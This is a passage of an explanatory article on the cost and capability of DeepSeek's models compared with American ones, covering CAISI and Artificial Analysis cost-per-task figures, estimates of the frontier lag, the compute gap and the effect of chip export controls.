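| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.091 | $0.274 |
| V4 Pro, prices CAISI used | $0.071 | $0.248 |
| V4 Pro, after the 75% cut | $0.018 | $0.062 |
| V4 Pro from 16 August, off-peak | $0.040 | $0.132 |
| V4 Pro from 16 August, peak | $0.081 | $0.264 |

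Within four months, V4 Pro went from slightly cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to four or five times cheaper, and then back to slightly cheaper during Chinese office hours. Cost comparisons therefore need to be dated.

### CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek cost more

For its first cost comparison, in September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, stated that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". As evidence, it compared two models. Across 13 benchmarks, an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1, a successor to V3, for a similar level of performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini.

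If GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than V3.1, then V3.1 cost about 54% more than GPT-5 mini. That is striking because DeepSeek is known for low prices, but the comparison does not cover the other two DeepSeek models or larger American ones. GPT-5 mini was OpenAI's budget version of GPT-5.

Critics objected that CAISI had tested old models. An article on MEXC cited Artificial Analysis as saying that DeepSeek's newer models performed as well as its earlier ones at prices more than 50% lower. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* also noted that CAISI had not tested V3.2, which DeepSeek released the same week.

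CAISI could hardly have tested a model that had just come out, but the objection still matters to anyone choosing a model. A 35% price cut would have made DeepSeek as cheap as GPT-5 mini. If its prices had halved and its models had used as many tokens as before, DeepSeek would have been about 23% cheaper. CAISI's finding may have been right for V3.1 but already out of date for DeepSeek's customers.

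The MEXC article also said that CAISI had ignored the option of running DeepSeek's open-weight models on one's own hardware. That still costs money, though, since someone has to buy or rent the chips and keep them in use. CAISI's list of American models also included gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released with open weights.

The announcement's political framing gave readers another reason for suspicion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in it that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". But seven months later CAISI found DeepSeek cheaper than its American counterpart, which would be surprising if the agency had designed its cost comparisons to make DeepSeek look bad.

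### CAISI's 2026 comparison

On 1 May 2026, CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, and CAISI gave no average. V4 Pro could therefore be the more expensive model for some users, depending on their mix of tasks.

To choose the American model, CAISI excluded any that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Excluding models by token price is a weakness in a study of cost per task, because a model with expensive tokens might need few enough of them to be cheaper overall. CAISI calls GPT-5.4 mini the "most cost-competitive" American reference model, but it could have excluded a more cost-competitive one.

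GPT-5.4 mini was close to V4 Pro in ability. Of the eight benchmarks with scores for both models, they tied on two and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on six. CAISI's overall scores were 800 for V4 Pro and 749 for GPT-5.4 mini, with overlapping margins of error. On CAISI's scale, that gap gives V4 Pro about 1.3 times the odds of solving a given task. The comparison therefore doesn't make V4 Pro look cheap by setting it against a stronger, more expensive model such as GPT-5.5, which scored 1,260.

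CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. Without that rule, a model could look cheap by giving up early or giving short, wrong answers. But the rule leaves out the cost of failures and most of the hardest tasks. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 computer security challenges, each model solved about 32%, so the cost comparison can cover at most about a third of the challenges. It may cover far fewer, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of them and estimated its score on the full set. On GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, the models scored 87% and 90%, so at least 77% of the questions must have been solved by both.

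The omitted failures could change the result in either direction. In *OckBench*, models often wrote a great deal on problems they rarely solved, and the amount varied widely. CAISI's results do not show whether V4 Pro reasons longer than GPT-5.4 mini before giving a wrong answer. If it does, its actual cost is higher than CAISI's figures suggest.

CAISI calculated costs from the developers' list prices, although it ran V4 Pro on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips. This was sensible for a study of what customers pay, since CAISI's own bill would have depended on how efficiently it used the chips. But the result depended on a price that DeepSeek later cut by 75% for new input, cached input and output alike. With the same token counts, V4 Pro would then have been 65% to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini across all seven benchmarks.

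CAISI left two of its nine benchmarks out of the cost comparison. It excluded PortBench, in which models translate software into another programming language, because PortBench awards partial scores and CAISI's cost method could only handle tasks that a model either solves or fails. It excluded ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, because of technical problems running GPT-5.4 mini. Neither reason suggests cherry-picking, but the remaining seven are a narrow selection. Three are school or university mathematics contests and two are sets of science questions. Only the security challenges and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, involve long work by an agent. The "five out of seven" result therefore mostly reflects the cost of short questions with long answers, while the cost of running agents depends much more on input and caching.

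CAISI ran both models at their highest reasoning setting. This is reasonable for measuring ability, but many customers would choose a lower setting. *The Reasoning Tax* found that extra effort often brought only small gains in accuracy while raising the share of spending that went to reasoning.

### Artificial Analysis and the changing price of a test

Artificial Analysis, a firm in San Francisco, runs hundreds of models on a collection of benchmarks and combines the results into a score called the Intelligence Index. It also adds up what each model costs to run. Unlike CAISI, it includes the cost of tasks the model fails.

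When V4 came out in April 2026, it looked expensive by DeepSeek's standards. V4 Pro cost $1,071 to run on the whole index, 15 times as much as V3.2, and scored 52, compared with 42 for V3.2. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cost $948 and scored 54. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $4,811, or 4.5 times as much as V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis attributed V4 Pro's cost partly to its long answers, which came to 190 million tokens. At $3.48 per million, those tokens account for about $660 of the $1,071.

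The 75% price cut reduced the bill to $268, according to survival8 (2026), a blog that cited the South China Morning Post. Opus 4.7's bill of $4,811 was now about 18 times as large, although neither model had changed.

In June, Artificial Analysis moved the index towards tasks for agents and began to report cost per task, which is the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks. It put V4 Pro at $0.04, GPT-5.5 at $0.99 and the new Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.78 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That made Opus about 45 times as expensive as V4 Pro. The firm had also begun to show how cached input affected each model's cost. This probably helped DeepSeek, which discounted cached input more heavily than its rivals did.

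In under two months, V4 Pro went from 4.5 to about 45 times cheaper than Anthropic's best available model. DeepSeek's price cut accounts for a factor of four. The rest came from different tasks, a different Claude model and probably the treatment of cached text.

### Between 100 times cheaper and less than twice as cheap

DeepSeek released the finished version of V4-Flash on 31 July. It scored 50 on the index, six points more than the larger V4 Pro scored at the time. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026), a Reuters story, reported an average cost of three cents per task and called the model more than 100 times cheaper than Claude Fable 5. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* used the same firm's data to compare V4-Flash with models of similar ability.

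| Model | Score | Cost per task | Compared with V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 50 | $0.03 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.05 | 1.7 times |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 50 | $0.50 | 17 times |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.86 | 29 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | at least 59 | $1.86 | 62 times |
| Claude Fable 5 | at least 59 | $3.15 | 105 times |

These numbers support both "more than 100 times cheaper" and "less than twice as cheap". The ratio for Fable 5 shows how much more a customer paid for one of the best models. The ratio for Luna shows how much a customer satisfied with V4-Flash's level saved by choosing DeepSeek. This second ratio is the better test of whether DeepSeek was unusually cheap for its ability. Google's model shows that not every American company had matched DeepSeek's price, even at the same score.

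The day before V4-Flash came out, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. At the old price, Luna would have cost about $0.25 per task, eight times as much as V4-Flash. The cut reduced DeepSeek's apparent cost advantage to less than twofold before anyone had tested the new V4-Flash. OpenAI attributed the cut to greater efficiency, including improvements GPT-5.6 Sol had made to the code that runs OpenAI's models.

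The figures for Luna don't quite agree. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in its announcement that V4-Flash cost about 60% less than Luna per task, even after the cut. In *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026), Willison read V4-Flash's cost off the firm's chart as about $0.028. Luna would then cost about $0.07 instead of $0.05, or 2.5 times as much as V4-Flash. Artificial Analysis regularly updates its estimates of how much input each model reads from cache, which might explain the difference.

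*Benchmarking Costs Climb* disclosed that Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, has invested in Artificial Analysis, whose data DeepLearning.AI's newsletter relies on. The investment gives neither company an obvious reason to favour DeepSeek.

Three cents was the average cost of a single task, but some reports misunderstood the figure. The Next Web's *DeepSeek's V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* described it as the cost of running the model through a full benchmark suite. V4-Flash wrote about 206 million tokens on the index, which alone cost about $58 at $0.28 per million.

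Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) compared token prices instead. The same amount of output cost 28 cents from V4-Flash and $25 from Opus 4.8, or 89 times as much. By the firm's measure of cost per task, Opus 4.8 had cost about 60 times as much.

### After the price rise

DeepSeek's lead over Luna lasted about two weeks. After the August price rise, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* reported new results from Artificial Analysis:

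| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | $0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 52 | $0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, finished version | 53 | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57 | $0.40 |

Luna now cost less than half as much as V4-Flash for the same score. V4-Flash's cost had risen almost fourfold, in line with DeepSeek's peak-hour price increases, so the evaluating firm evidently used peak prices. At off-peak rates, V4-Flash would cost about $0.055 per task, level with Luna. Fable 5, at $3.15 per task, now cost about 29 times as much as V4-Flash at peak prices, down from 105 times.

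V4.1-Flash, released in September, had lower token prices, but the firm had changed the index again, so its figures can't be set beside those in August's tables. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* compares it with an American model of almost the same score, from SpaceXAI:

| | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, peak prices | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 40 | 39 |
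| New input, per million tokens | $0.30 | $2.00 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.006 | $0.30 |
| Output, per million tokens | $1.20 | $6.00 |
| Output tokens for the whole index | 253 million | 77 million |
| Cost of the whole index | $477 | $1,404 |
| Cost per task | $0.27 | $1.04 |

Grok's token prices are 5 to 50 times as high as V4.1-Flash's, but running it on the whole index cost only 2.9 times as much. V4.1-Flash's output tokens are priced at a fifth of Grok's, but it generated more than three times as many, so its output cost only a third less (about $304, compared with about $462 for Grok). The saving on input was much larger, with V4.1-Flash's input costing about $173 and Grok's about $942.

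Per task, Grok cost 3.9 times as much instead of 2.9. The firm's later pages describe cost per task as a weighted average, whereas in June it had divided the total cost by the number of tasks. Weighting can make a large difference. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a later version of the index in which a set of 3,000 factual questions and a set of 91 long office projects each count for 15% of the score. In a simple average, the projects would count for very little.

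That later version also includes much harder tasks. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析* puts the finished V4-Pro at $1.77 per task, seven times its cost in August. Its listed prices are the same, and the rise comes from changes to the test. The model scored only 23. It used about 13 billion input tokens and 119 million output tokens. Even if every input token had come from cache, the input would have cost more than the output.

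### What the bill leaves out

Artificial Analysis includes the cost of failed tasks, but its cost per task is still the average cost of an attempt. Readers can't use the index score to convert that into a cost per success, because the score combines the share of tasks a model solves with ratings from judges who compare pairs of answers and a measure of how often the model invents facts.

A customer also has to find the failures. If a reviewer earning $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each answer, that adds $5, bringing the total to $5.03 with V4-Flash and $8.15 with Fable 5. Fable 5 then costs 1.6 times as much as V4-Flash, rather than 105 times. At those totals, V4-Flash costs more per correct answer if it is right less than about 62% as often as Fable 5. Where a program can check the answers, as with much software, checking costs almost nothing and V4-Flash's low price matters far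 more.

Checking answers is especially important with DeepSeek's models because they rarely decline questions they can't answer correctly. On a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, the finished V4-Flash answered 37% of the questions correctly. It gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 84% of the rest, or about 53% of all questions. In April, the 84% figure had been 96% for V4-Flash and 94% for V4 Pro. Some rivals do no better, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at 85%. In October, *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* (Ferreira, 2026) still found V4.1-Flash more prone to hallucination than its proprietary competitors. The token cost of an invented answer doesn't include the losses it causes the user, which can be much larger.

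The cheapest model may also be slow. V4-Pro took 19.7 minutes per task on the harder index, against a median of 14 for comparable models. At a lower reasoning setting, it took 15.4 minutes and lost only two points. V4.1-Flash averaged about seven minutes per task. It finished faster than Grok 4.5 despite writing much longer answers, because it wrote them at nearly four times the speed.

Cost per task also doesn't measure how much a harder task is worth. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CAISI's security challenges, and V4 Pro solved 32%. Someone who needs a solution that only GPT-5.5 can find gains nothing from a cheaper attempt by V4 Pro. For routine work such as sorting bug reports or matching invoices, where the weaker model is good enough, the extra ability may be worth nothing. Rai describes talk of a DeepSeek "death zone", in which no one would need models that were more expensive or less capable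 than DeepSeek's. A more expensive model that is also more capable is outside that zone.

Customers who use open-weight models don't have to pay the developer's price, or even use its servers. A compressed version of V4-Flash runs on a machine with 110 gigabytes of memory, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Running the model locally suits people who need to keep their data private, but it is less likely to save money, because a server is cheap per token only when it answers many users at once.

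Buying from another host is often more practical. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists 13 providers, whose median prices per million tokens are still $0.14 for new input and $0.28 for output, the same as DeepSeek's before August. The firm's blended price implies about $0.028 per million tokens for cached input, ten times what DeepSeek used to charge. The agent task with 900,000 cached tokens would cost about 4.4 cents at the median prices. It would cost the same at DeepSeek's August off-peak rates and twice as much at peak hours.

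## What the costs implied about the gap to the frontier

DeepSeek's models give their users a lot of ability per dollar. In early 2025, many people took its low costs as a sign that China had caught up with the United States. But a company can be behind in three different ways:

1. In time. The frontier gap, or lag, is how many months ago the best available models had the ability that the company's own model has now.
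2. In compute. Rivals may have many times more computing for experiments, training and serving users.
3. In ability per dollar. Rivals may get a better model for the same money.

Suppose a company eight months behind the leaders finds a way to train its models at half the cost. If it trains the model it had planned and keeps the money it saves, it gets more ability per dollar, but it is still eight months behind and has no more chips. It shortens the lag only if it spends the savings on a better model. If it publishes the method, as DeepSeek usually does, its rivals can also use the method on their larger clusters.

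Being late also makes training cheaper. If costs fall fourfold a year, a company that matches a rival's $30 million model eight months later pays only about $12 million, or 2.5 times less (4^(8/12)). The company gets this discount even if its methods are no better than anyone else's, so a low training cost may partly result from lagging.

### How far behind DeepSeek was in 2025

Amodei wrote in January 2025 that V3 came close to American models "7-10 months older". He was measuring the time between training runs, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet and V3 were released only six months apart. Epoch AI also estimated a six-month gap that January, but in the efficiency of DeepSeek's methods. The two estimates are close, though Amodei's is a minimum because he thought V3 was still weaker than Sonnet.

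R1 was closer to the frontier. DeepSeek quoted results for both R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish comparisons that favor them.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, makes it possible to follow the lag over a longer period. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of between 4 and 14 months. The next table uses the index to place three DeepSeek models between the American models just below and above them:

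| DeepSeek model | Score | American model just below | American model just above | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | 139.3 | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | o1, December 2024 (142.7) | 1–4 months |
| R1 update, May 2025 | 141.8 | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | o1, December 2024 (142.7) | 5–9 months |
| V3.2, December 2025 | 144.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 (144.0) | o3, April 2025 (146.8) | about 8 months |

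The scores have margins of error of a few points, so the lags are approximate. Still, DeepSeek appears to have been unusually close to the frontier when Nvidia's shares crashed. Between January and December 2025, DeepSeek's best score rose by about 5 points, while the best American score rose by about 11.

Amodei had predicted that several companies would be able to build good reasoning models cheaply only for a short time, as spending on reasoning training rose to hundreds of millions of dollars.

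### How CAISI measured eight months

In May 2026, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It used an approach based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. The models are treated as pupils and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

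A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then plotted each model's ability against its release date and drew a trend line through the leading models of each country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

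CAISI gave V4 Pro a score of 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, a score of 1,260. On this scale, 200 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by three. The difference of 460 points therefore multiplies them by 3^(460/200), or about 12. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) The difficulty of the task cancels out when one model's odds are divided by the other's, so the factor is the same for every task, but its effect on the chance of success varies:

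| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

If the margins of error of the two scores are independent, the factor could be anywhere from 10 to 16.

The models' benchmark results look much closer than 12 to 1. On CAISI's security challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 Pro 32%, an odds ratio of about 5 to 1. On GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, the ratio is less than 3 to 1. CAISI's calculation could still be right, because a benchmark usually contains many tasks too easy or too hard to separate the models. If a benchmark had equal numbers of tasks that V4 Pro had a 1%, 50% and 99% chance of solving, V4 Pro would score 50%. GPT-5.5, with 12 times the odds on every task, would score only 68%.

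V4 Pro's performance was also uneven across subjects, which a single score doesn't show. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, though it used three benchmarks for mathematics and only one each for computer security and abstract reasoning. V4 Pro was almost level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics and far behind in the other two. Giving mathematics more weight would have shortened the estimated lag.

### Eight months or two

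On DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Those models were only about two months old, so DeepSeek's results imply a lag of two months instead of eight. The difference depends largely on which tests are included. CAISI's results for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
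| FrontierScience (science problems) | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security challenges) | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (translating software) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 63% | 46% |

CAISI kept PortBench private, and the ARC Prize Foundation has shown the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to only a few outsiders, so developers could hardly have trained their models on either test. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 and 17 points on these two, but by no more than 5 on the first four tests in the table, which are all public.

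One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned V4 Pro to well-known tests, or that some of those tests' questions ended up in its training data. But the held-out tests also require different skills. The fairest comparison is between the two software tests, where Opus 4.6's lead grew from 5 points on the public one to 16 on the private one. Even these two differ, since the private test involves translating a whole program and the public one involves fixing bugs.

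CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, gave all models the same token budgets and agent software, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. Eight months is therefore the better estimate of how far V4 Pro trails the frontier in general ability. Two months may still be about right for a user whose work closely resembles DeepSeek's benchmarks.

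### Estimates after May 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a somewhat shorter lag in computer security. It estimated that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed American models released four to seven months before them, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). These figures come from 70 short tests of specific skills. On a simulated attack on a company network, which requires many steps in sequence, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier in security even when it was released.

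Epoch AI (2026) estimated an even shorter lag for open-weight models, averaging four months since January, with a gap of 8 points on its index. But it also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. The two estimates are consistent only if the frontier had recently been rising much faster than usual. The lag in months can therefore shrink even when the gap in ability doesn't.

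By the summer, the leading Chinese model was no longer DeepSeek's. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that developers preferred its web pages to those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found that the lag depended heavily on the test:

| Kimi K3's results on | Lag behind the American frontier |
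|---|---|
| Building web pages | none |
| Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | more than 7 months |

scaling01 preferred Epoch AI's index because it takes the difficulty of each benchmark into account, whereas agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the other index. K3's score on Epoch AI's index was only a preliminary estimate from a few benchmarks. The security tests support the longer lags, though. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps of the simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 known flaws in browser software, it never managed to take full control of the program, which the best American models did 20 times on average.

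All these estimates measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's present level. scaling01 also estimated that Chinese models would reach the present American level about 11 months after the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. This forecast is less certain because it assumes that existing trends continue. Measuring from release dates can also understate the lag. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview in February, six weeks before its launch.

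DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash again looked about two months behind the frontier, because it came out in September and, on the company's own benchmarks, beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. Franzen wrote that early outside tests showed good performance for the price but no clear lead in ability.

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) argues that China's strength lies in having dozens of capable developers. If so, DeepSeek may be further behind the frontier than China as a whole, since another Chinese company may be ahead of it at any given time.

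### What a gap of 3% means

In April 2026, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* reported a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Less than three weeks later, CAISI published its estimate of the gap, which was eight months. The two figures may be compatible, because a small percentage gap can correspond to many months.

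On Epoch AI's index, K3's estimated score of 155.5 is 2.8% lower than Fable 5's 160, but K3 was about five months behind. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50, K3 would be 7.5% behind, with no change in either model's ability.

On ordinary tests, the gap between two models looks small when both score near the top. V4 Pro answered 90% of GPQA-Diamond's questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 96%, a difference of only six percentage points, but V4 Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes.

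Bloomberg Intelligence's figures have the same problem. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap on LiveBench, a collection of tests, was 10–15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash reduced it to about 3% in September, scoring 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. This is good evidence that Chinese models were catching up on LiveBench, although only 3 of the top 15 models were Chinese. It doesn't show how many months behind they remained.

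### A tenth of the computing

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing to train as o1 (4 × 10²⁴ FLOP versus 4 × 10²⁵). The o1 figure is speculative and based on the assumptions that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that the additional training took relatively little computing.

Chinese developers in general had a similar disadvantage. As of January 2025, Epoch AI found that training compute for the largest Chinese language models had been growing 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold elsewhere. At 2.9-fold a year, Chinese developers would need about two years to match the compute others had already reached, which implies a gap of about eight times (2.9²).

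DeepSeek barely increased its training compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2 used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 5% more than R1. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times the V3.2 figure.

More computing does not always produce a better model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, took almost 90 times as much computing as R1, yet it scored slightly lower on the Capabilities Index. Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size, and R1 benefited from reasoning training. DeepSeek clearly got far more from its chips than xAI did, but OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to beat.

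In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that better efficiency probably could not make up for a tenfold gap in computing. Copying ideas helps the leaders too, and distillation probably reduces the computing needed only several-fold. To close the gap, a company with few chips would have to invent better methods faster than its rivals. It has more reason to take risks on unusual methods that could save a lot of computing, but it can run fewer experiments, and some methods help only in very large training runs. The leading American companies also pay junior researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of computing, developed modern language models and the first reasoning models.

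The author was not very confident in this conclusion, since the evidence was limited and another breakthrough like reasoning could upset it. He guessed that the compute gap had not changed much over time, and that this was why the gap in ability hadn't either. He thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, was more pessimistic about China's position and said the gap might be widening.

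By a rough calculation, a company with equally good methods but a tenth of the leaders' computing would be about nine months behind them. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year. If methods also become four times as efficient each year, the leaders' effective compute grows 20-fold a year, so it takes about nine months to grow tenfold (20^0.77 ≈ 10). If efficiency grows anywhere from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year, the lag ranges from 11 months down to 7.

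That is close to the lag that Epoch AI and CAISI measured. DeepSeek's methods could therefore have been about as good as those of the leading American companies, and it could still have been seven or eight months behind only because it had less computing power. Its low training cost shows how efficiently it worked, but the leaders could have been just as efficient while having ten times as much computing power.

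### Whether cheaper training reduced the demand for chips

Investors sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 partly because they thought AI companies would need fewer chips if they could train models as cheaply as DeepSeek. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling". He thought better models were so valuable that companies would spend any savings on making them. He predicted that American companies would soon apply DeepSeek's methods to training runs costing billions of dollars.

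The investors would be right if companies only wanted to keep making models as good as V3. With costs falling fourfold a year, each new version would need a quarter of the previous year's budget. The investors also overestimated how much of the demand for compute comes from final training runs. Those runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute, so halving their cost would reduce that spending by about 5% if other costs stayed the same.

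DeepSeek's spending on infrastructure rose sharply in 2026, which fits Amodei's account. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) named computing power as the main priority of the October round and said that DeepSeek was building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. V3 had 671 billion parameters, and the article quoted an industry analyst who expected most leading Chinese models to grow to between 5 and 8 trillion in 2027.

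DeepSeek used some of its savings to make a cheaper model, V4-Flash. It also trained the much larger V4-Pro, but lacked the high-end chips to serve it widely.

American companies also kept spending. Stanford's index put private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion. According to Epoch AI, the companies' data-centre construction was larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks, and the leading developers would soon have data centres with millions of chips.

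Cheap training did not reduce total demand, which rose over the next two years. DeepSeek's efficiency may not have caused the increase, since American companies had planned much of their spending before R1. The spending may also have been unwise, because companies can buy too many chips even while their models are improving.

### Whether export controls had failed

Many people saw V3 as proof that the United States could not hold China back by restricting chip sales. Amodei gave several reasons to disagree:

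1. DeepSeek did not have to manage with very few chips. He cited SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips and guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had.
2. DeepSeek could have bought many of those chips legally. The United States allowed sales of the H800 until October 2023 and was still allowing sales of the H20 in January 2025.
3. The controls were meant to keep China from getting millions of chips. Smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth, but hardly a hundred billion.
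4. Better methods make every chip more useful, which makes it more important to control who gets them.

The point about smuggling at scale is persuasive, because a training run on 2,048 chips is weak evidence of whether a country can obtain a million. The argument that DeepSeek had plenty of chips is now less convincing, because its reported finances suggest that it may have had considerably fewer than 50,000, or that High-Flyer owned most of them. If DeepSeek had few chips, it did well despite a shortage, which is closer to what the critics claimed.

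Amodei also wrote that the controls were not the main reason DeepSeek innovated. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that the embargo on high-end chips was the company's biggest problem. His statement supports both sides, since it suggests that the controls were slowing DeepSeek down and that the company had a strong reason to find ways around them.

Robert Lea, the analyst behind Bloomberg Intelligence's figures, makes one of the better cases against Amodei's confidence. By October 2026, four years after the first controls, he found that the gap on LiveBench had fallen to its lowest level ever. He wrote that China's progress cast further doubt on whether the United States could keep its dominance in AI. Bloomberg, reporting on his analysis, added that Chinese researchers were getting better at adapting their models to Chinese chips, which it said raised doubts about the export restrictions.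 Together with Epoch AI's point that scarcity encourages efficiency, this suggests that the controls may be helping to create the competitors they were meant to stop.

Lea himself warned that such rankings keep changing, and LiveBench does not measure how many users a country's chips can serve. DeepSeek's shortage of high-end chips for V4-Pro suggests that the capacity to serve users was still a serious constraint in 2026. Yet if the controls were meant to make China fall further behind, most estimates of the lag up to the autumn of 2026 show no sign that they did. Amodei had expected the difference in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters, so the effect may have been delayed.

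In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing both export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The same month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models. If that is right, blocking distillation could lengthen the lag even if China's chip supply stayed the same, which would make it hard to tell how much of the change was due to export controls.
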